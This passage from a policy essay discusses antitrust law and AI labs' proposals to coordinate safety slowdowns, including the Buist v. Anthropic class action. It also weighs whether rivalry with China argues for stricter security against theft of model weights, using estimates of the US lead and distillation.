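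His earlier remarks help explain this view. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy. An agreement to slow those releases would weaken the competition he wants to protect.

Some smaller companies have similar fears. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, says some lawmakers also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

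In a post archived by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic replies that the company designs its proposals to burden frontier labs and help smaller competitors. The writer notes that SB 53 exempts developers below a revenue threshold, and says Anthropic would slow only the best models while letting others catch up. This is a reasonable answer for a limit on pace, but it is less convincing for a security floor, which has to cover any lab whose model is worth stealing, including one that is catching up.

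Schnabel and Crane reply that the exemption would also protect startups, which now have fewer ways to cooperate because none belongs to the Forum. The bill imposes no rules that could keep a new company out. But Anthropic is separately asking for binding regulation, so the combination that worries Ferguson could still happen.

### Whether current law is enough

Other current and former officials doubt that labs need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the DOJ's antitrust division, says that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security, and that AI companies can deliver safe and secure products without coordinating. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argues that existing laws deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products and contain no exception for AI.

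Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, also thinks current law leaves room for cooperation. On 17 September he said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He added that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI.

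The lack of requests weakens the claim that antitrust fears are the main obstacle, since a lab that wanted to cooperate could have asked DOJ what it would allow. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission to share warnings about thieves.

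OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't see why the three would need a waiver to talk about it. His statement supports Kanter's view, at least for discussions, but it doesn't show that the labs could lawfully agree to a delay.

Many outside lawyers prefer guidance to a new law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked unnamed antitrust experts about joint agreements to slow AI. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate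 over an exemption suggests.

The best reply is that neither a meeting nor guidance protects labs from private lawsuits. One such lawsuit began the day after Woodward made his offer.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

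The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. It has no secret messages or witness from inside a company, which plaintiffs in cases like this often look for. It alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer. They treat Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption as the acceptance, and Lehane's statement the next day about several weeks of joint work as the confirmation.

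The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's call for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't have to, because safety is not a defence.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove an agreement. A company may lawfully listen to a rival's public proposal and independently decide to do something similar. Altman could have meant that OpenAI would act alone, and Lehane described joint work on safety, which need not include a promise to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm, and the new models that Anthropic and Google both released in the following two months could make that harder.

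Stan's account dates from two days after the filing and describes only the plaintiffs' side. There is no known ruling on their claims. If a court dismisses the case because public statements don't amount to an agreement, executives could discuss pace with less fear. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and defending the case could be expensive even if the companies win. In the meantime, company lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from saying publicly that they would slow down if others did. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company making nearly that promise.

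The alleged harm in *Buist* is slower improvement. A minimum security standard is different because labs that agree to meet SL3 can still compete to improve their models. Strict security does slow labs down, so plaintiffs could still complain, but the labs could answer that the delay is a side effect of a legitimate standard. They couldn't use that defense for an agreement meant only to slow them down.

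Labs would still have to be careful about how they agree on a standard. If one lab publicly offers to reach SL4 provided its rivals do too, and they accept, plaintiffs could describe the exchange in the same terms as *Buist*.

### Disagreements about law and about trust

The disagreement about current law is fairly small. Schnabel and Crane think it presumably permits some sharing of information about AI risks, and Kanter thinks it permits legitimate security cooperation in general. They differ mainly on how much certainty companies need. As Lawfare suggested in March, DOJ and the FTC could provide some of that certainty by updating their guidance to say they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

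There is even less legal disagreement about a joint delay. Schnabel and Crane want a new law because a court might find such a delay illegal, while Ferguson is suspicious of changing the law to allow it. The dispute is about whether slower AI development is worth the loss of competition, which is a decision for Congress under *Professional Engineers*.

Kanter claims that companies can deliver secure products without coordinating. This claim about incentives is reasonable for security measures that pay for themselves, but weaker when a thief can steal from whichever lab is least secure. Khan's argument also has a gap. Product laws may give a lab little reason to prevent the theft of a model, because the people harmed by the theft may never have bought anything from that lab.

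Much of the remaining disagreement is about trust. Ferguson and Gomez suspect that large labs would use an exemption to protect their position. Better legal drafting can't disprove this, but Congress could limit any damage by putting an end date on every joint delay, making notices public after a set time and restoring the FTC's role.

Congress could also separate the two requests by passing the protection for sharing information, extending it to minimum security controls that every lab may exceed, and voting on joint delays later. This would suit a security floor better than the present bill does and require less trust in the labs. It would also test the labs' explanation for cooperating so little, since companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent", as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says in the sponsors' press release.

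## Whether competition with China argues for or against stricter security

If all American labs tightened security together, none would fall behind the others, but all of them might lose ground to Chinese labs. Rivalry with China is also a reason for stricter security, because Chinese companies or intelligence services could steal whatever American labs leave exposed. Which consideration matters more depends on how long the security work delays American labs, how likely a theft is without it, and how much a thief would gain.

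### Two arguments from the same rivalry

The case against stricter security has four steps:

1. Isolated networks, approval steps and vetting slow American labs.
2. Chinese labs keep going at their usual speed.
3. America's lead therefore shrinks by roughly the length of the delay.
4. A smaller lead makes it likelier that China will build the most powerful AI first and gain a military advantage from it.

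People usually make this argument about slowing AI in general, not about protecting it from theft. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has said that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which quotes him, notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on the chipmaker Nvidia's foreign sales. That is hard to reconcile with his concern about the lead, but it doesn't refute the argument.

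*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks labs in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. By that rule, they could accept a delay of a few weeks but not one of a year.

The case for stricter security starts from theft:

1. Chinese spies or companies can steal models and methods from poorly protected American labs.
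2. A theft gives the thief at once what would otherwise take months of work.
3. Faster American research therefore speeds up China too, as long as the results are easy to steal.
4. So labs that move a little more slowly behind strong defences preserve more of the lead than labs that race ahead without them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case early, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lab might lose out to American competitors if it alone adopted security measures that slowed its research by 10%, but that the country would gain if every lab adopted them, because progress at 90% of the usual speed that stays in the country is better than having everything stolen. That is plainly true if theft is certain and total, but the comparison doesn't show what to do if theft is only fairly likely or would erase only part of the lead.

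Both sides want the US to stay ahead, so most of their disagreement is about facts.

### How far ahead American labs are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, by then 14 months old. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score for each model. It measures the gap on each day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal.

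This method measures how long ago American labs were where Chinese labs are now. The result equals the time Chinese labs need to reach the current American level only if both sides advance at the same speed. If Chinese labs advanced at two thirds of the American speed, a seven-month gap would mean they needed 10.5 months. scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear in steps. A gap measured from one release to another can therefore be too long or too short. Fitting smooth curves to the scores reduces this problem.

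Release dates may also understate the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a synthesis of the estimates in December 2026. It adds two months to the gap because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is the writer's own estimate.

More recent figures vary. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint US and UK government assessment put Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine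 months as Chinese labs lost access to rented chips and to American models' outputs. These estimates rely on different tests, so they don't establish a trend, but seven months is a reasonable middle value.

### What Chinese labs gain by following

Seven months is a small lead considering how many more chips American labs have. The Institute for Progress calculated that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, it estimated that this advantage alone should give the US a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, it estimated that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

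Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months of lead. By that measure, the 6.5 months recovered through distillation are worth two doublings, about what Chinese labs would gain from having four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk accepts these figures and adds other benefits of following, which it calls "drafting" after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A lab that waits a few months can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the original price, use methods that American labs have already proved, and perhaps steal secrets. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

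| Source | Estimate | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average gap of 7 months; range of 4 to 14 | Comparing capability scores, 2023–2025 |
| Institute for Progress | 13 months from computing power alone, of which distillation recovers 6.5 | Past link between computing power and capability, plus distillation experiments |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months now; 13–14 without following | Combining published estimates with the writer's judgement |
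| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | Expected effect of tighter chip rules and defences against distillation |

Nobody has directly measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' abilities, for reasons given in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The cleanest test would be to train a Chinese lab's model twice, with and without the distilled data. But outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding skill is easier to distil or because Chinese labs chose to work on profitable skills.

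If Chinese labs use their chips more efficiently, distillation accounts for less of their progress. ChinaTalk finds this unlikely because American labs can run more experiments and efficient Chinese methods also spread to the US. But AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in efficiency research. The 6.5-month figure is therefore only a plausible estimate.

### A break-even calculation

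Suppose the US leads by *L* months, hardening delays American labs by *d* months, and a theft would erase the whole lead. The chance of theft is *p* without hardening and *q* with it. On average, the US keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *p*) months without hardening and (*L* − *d*)(1 − *q*) months with it. Hardening preserves more of the lead if

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*/*L*).

Suppose the lead is seven months, hardening causes a 1.5-month delay (about as long as Anthropic's postponement of its next training run), and the chance of theft after hardening is 10%. The expected lead with hardening is then 5.5 × 0.9, or 4.95 months. Without hardening, the expected lead is shorter than that if the chance of theft is above about 29%.

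The table shows the threshold for other delays and other levels of remaining risk.

| Delay from hardening | 5% risk remains | 10% risk remains | 20% risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 12% | 16% | 26% |
| 1.5 months | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| 3 months | 46% | 49% | 54% |

A longer lead makes hardening easier to justify. If hardening causes a 1.5-month delay and leaves a 10% risk of theft, it is justified when the risk without it exceeds 25% for a nine-month lead, or 44% for a four-month lead. Lasting rules, unlike a single delay, keep reducing the lead. If they slow research by 10%, as in Aschenbrenner's example, they use up 1.5 months of lead in 15 months and three months in 30. The chance that someone has stolen a model also grows over that time.

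The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that theft erases the lead. If a theft took away only half the lead, the threshold would rise from 29% to 51%. If it took away less than about 1.6 months, the 1.5-month delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if theft were otherwise certain.

The formula also treats all American labs as one, which leaves out the weakest-link problem. It therefore applies better to an industry-wide minimum security standard than to one lab's decision.

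The 29% threshold is based only on the average lead. At that risk of theft, hardening leaves the average unchanged but cuts the chance of losing the whole lead from 29% to 10%. A government willing to accept a slightly shorter lead to reduce the chance of losing all of it should therefore harden at a risk of theft below 29%.

### What the known thefts show

The clearest case involving China concerns algorithmic secrets. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

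Ding didn't need any of the advanced techniques that SL5 is meant to stop. Tighter limits on what employees can read and copy, such as those at SL3, might have stopped him or exposed him sooner, and they delay research much less than an air-gapped network does. His case is therefore better evidence for moderate hardening than for the most disruptive measures. It also provides little evidence of how much such a theft is worth, since the files were mostly about Google's own equipment.

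The 2023 theft of research information from OpenAI's messaging system shows that outsiders can also get in, but nobody has publicly tied it to China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed theft of model weights, though a lab may have reasons to keep an attempt secret.

This record is too thin to show whether the chance of theft is above or below 29%. People who think states could steal from almost any lab today would put the chance much higher, but they should also doubt that hardening would reduce it to 10%. If hardening lowered it only from 60% to 50%, the expected lead would fall from 2.8 months to 2.75. A good case for strict security therefore has to show both that theft is likely now and that the new measures would prevent much of it.

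### Whether a thief could use stolen weights

A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it. In 2025 Chinese labs struggled to run even their own models. Moonshot admitted that its new model Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the US can keep a large advantage even when Chinese models are equally good, because it has far more chips to run them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run.

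A shortage of computing power matters most if the thief wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of automated researchers. If China stole a model and ran it on a sixteenth of the computing power the US has, it would have roughly a sixteenth as many automated researchers. The theft would erase the American lead in models for a time, but the US would keep the advantage in chips that helped create that lead, so the lead would begin to grow again.

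The shortage hardly matters for narrower uses, such as planning cyberattacks or working on weapons. At RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000, which a state could afford many times over. Chip controls therefore do more to protect the commercial lead than to protect potential victims of these uses.

Chinese labs have also found ways around the shortage. 80,000 Hours estimates that by the end of 2027 about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips, which companies buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it. Thieves could move stolen weights the same way, but would risk discovery if they ran them on rented American hardware. The US government has recently tightened its rules on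 renting chips.

Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips is the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Security still matters, because the better chip controls work, the more a country short of chips gains from stealing the weights of a finished model. It would then need chips only to run the model, not to train it.

### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

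Chinese labs already learn a great deal from American models without breaking into a lab. Toner (2026) told senators that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, which she described as a breach of its terms of service. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months.

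The 16 million exchanges contained enough text to matter. CNAS cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in one of the main datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Strict protection of the weights would not have prevented any of this.

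Some know-how spreads without anyone copying outputs. Epoch AI describes researchers gossiping, moving between labs and rebuilding methods from public information. Just knowing that something is possible can help others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

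But these legal or semi-legal routes tend to leave the follower behind. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. Anthropic likewise says distillation can bring China within a few months of the US but not level with it.

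Chinese labs using distillation are about seven months behind, and stealing a frontier model's weights could erase roughly that gap. The thief could also use the model to produce unlimited training data, including its hidden reasoning, without the lab noticing.

Labs are closing off distillation, which is an easier way to copy a model's capabilities than stealing its weights. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If the defences last, a Chinese lab that used to rely on distillation has more reason to want the weights.

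The benefits of blocking distillation may not last. ChinaTalk reports that resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and that some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Even if a lab hides a coding model's reasoning, customers can still see the actions it takes on their computers. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, focused on coding. A lab can therefore block most of the data and still lose some of the most valuable part.

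Even so, blocking distillation is probably a less burdensome way to protect the lead than SL4. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation moves Chinese labs forward by about 6.5 months, halving that gain would add about three months to the US lead. Anthropic expects its measures against distillation to reduce revenue by about 5–7%, but they don't require its researchers to work on isolated networks. A lab that wants to stay ahead of China should probably block distillation before adopting the weight-protection rules that slow research most.

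Blocking distillation could also push Chinese labs to become independent. The Hindustan Times article, reprinted from The Economist, suggests that American labs may regret closing off access for this reason. ByteDance has accepted falling behind for now so it can build its own methods. But most Chinese labs have less revenue than ByteDance and fewer chips than their American rivals, so independence would probably take them a long time.

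### Whether a slower leader leaves less to copy

The case against strict security rests on the assumption that Chinese labs keep their speed when American labs slow down. That assumption is too pessimistic if half of Chinese labs' gains come from following American labs. The same article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can swing forward but can't overtake the boat.

ChinaTalk gives an example in which following the US gives China six months of progress. If American labs hold back new models for six more months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new outputs to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Slowing research itself, for instance by limiting computing power, would shrink the US lead more, though ChinaTalk says the US would probably still stay ahead.

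Competition with China can argue for or against stricter security, depending on whether a measure delays releases or slows research. Keeping a new model on an isolated network delays its release and denies Chinese labs access to it, but the lab may continue research at nearly full speed. Approval steps slow the research itself, so Chinese labs have less to follow later, but their own work continues in the meantime.

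If a 1.5-month delay in the US also slowed a follower that copies US work by half as much, the US lead would shrink by only 0.75 months, and the break-even chance of theft would fall from 29% to 20%. The follower probably wouldn't slow down right away, because a follower several months behind still has plenty of existing work to copy. A short delay might therefore shrink the lead by nearly the full length of the delay at first.

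Any lead is also temporary. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors can then afford it. Controls that raise this cost, such as export rules, delay the spread but may not prevent it permanently. Security against theft probably has the same limit, since it can stop China from getting a model today but not from building an equally good one later.

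The size of the delay matters as much as China's response. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a fair answer to the claim that any safety rule threatens the American lead. But the estimate doesn't cover strict isolation of research at SL4 or SL5, which could slow labs by much more.

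### Whether the lead is worth protecting

Both arguments assume that a lead of several months is valuable, and critics say that people assert this more often than they show it. Bauschard asks what the US would be leading in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better factory robots or more effective cyber defence. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, which a few extra points on a general test don't show. For example, a lead would matter if China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems couldn't detect the attack or recover from it.

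He also finds a tension between Amodei's warning that advanced AI might escape human control and his assumption, when discussing China, that such systems will obey the governments that own them. If control is the harder problem, a country that builds the most powerful AI first may not benefit from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticizes US policy for relying on "unspecified advantages" from reaching AGI first.

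Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies lead in building larger models and software agents, while China leads in AI for physical machines and wants to make its own chips. If so, a seven-month gap between chatbots is weak evidence of which country is meeting its goals.

The best answer to these critics is to name specific uses of capable models. Anthropic fears that an authoritarian government with better models than the US could gain lasting military superiority or deepen its repression at home. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's technology. It also warns that Chinese models as capable as Mythos would help Chinese hackers break into American infrastructure faster and more easily.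 These examples show that capable models are useful to a rival state, but not that a seven-month lead is decisive. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to stress the danger.

This criticism weakens the case for strict security less than the case against it. A stolen model could help attack a power grid even if no country ever gains a decisive lead, and the weights could pass from one thief to another. Bauschard himself accepts that democracies need competitive cyber defences. The case against strict security depends on each lost month mattering to national safety. If a few months' lead is worth little, a lab loses little by giving up a few weeks for better defences.

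Sytsma's analysis suggests that if controls only gain time, a lead can also be judged by how people use it. Sytsma recommends working on safeguards and addressing the other ingredients of an attack, such as the materials needed to turn an AI's instructions into a weapon. By this standard, a five-month lead spent on defences could be worth more than a seven-month lead spent on building the next model.

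### Whether secrecy makes conflict more likely

Strict security could also make China more afraid. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research division of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, on what Chinese leaders might do if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. They might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI projects before the US lead became permanent.

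Stricter security could make China more afraid of falling behind, because theft gives a country a way to keep up. If China can steal American models, it has less reason to use force to stop the US from building them. A sudden lockdown of American labs might also look like evidence of a breakthrough. This fear is another way that better security can raise the incentive to race.

On the other hand, weak security doesn't reliably reassure anyone. Chinese leaders can't be sure that their spies will get the next model in time, and a stolen model is less useful to a country that lacks the chips to run it widely. Poor defences help saboteurs as well as thieves. American labs could make stricter security less alarming to China by introducing it gradually and well before a breakthrough.

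Secrecy might also get in the way of an agreement to slow down, since each country would want proof that the other was complying. But the two sides could verify a limit on training by checking chips, electricity use and large computing jobs, which reveal much less than a model's weights or the method behind it. If the US slowed down under such an agreement, it would need good security more than before, because without it China could keep its promise not to train a larger model and still steal one from an American lab.

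The dispute over copying is already straining relations. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American labs have recast a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. When US officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended it as standard practice. According to a US official quoted by The Straits Times, the regulators were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Protecting weights may therefore cause less friction than cutting off distillation, since the Chinese side publicly defends distillation but not the theft of weights.

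Anthropic also thinks that limited cooperation with China is possible on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because China would benefit too. The United States and China have a similar shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models. The two governments could warn each other about them, or publish the minimum security each expects of its labs, without giving each other access to any model.
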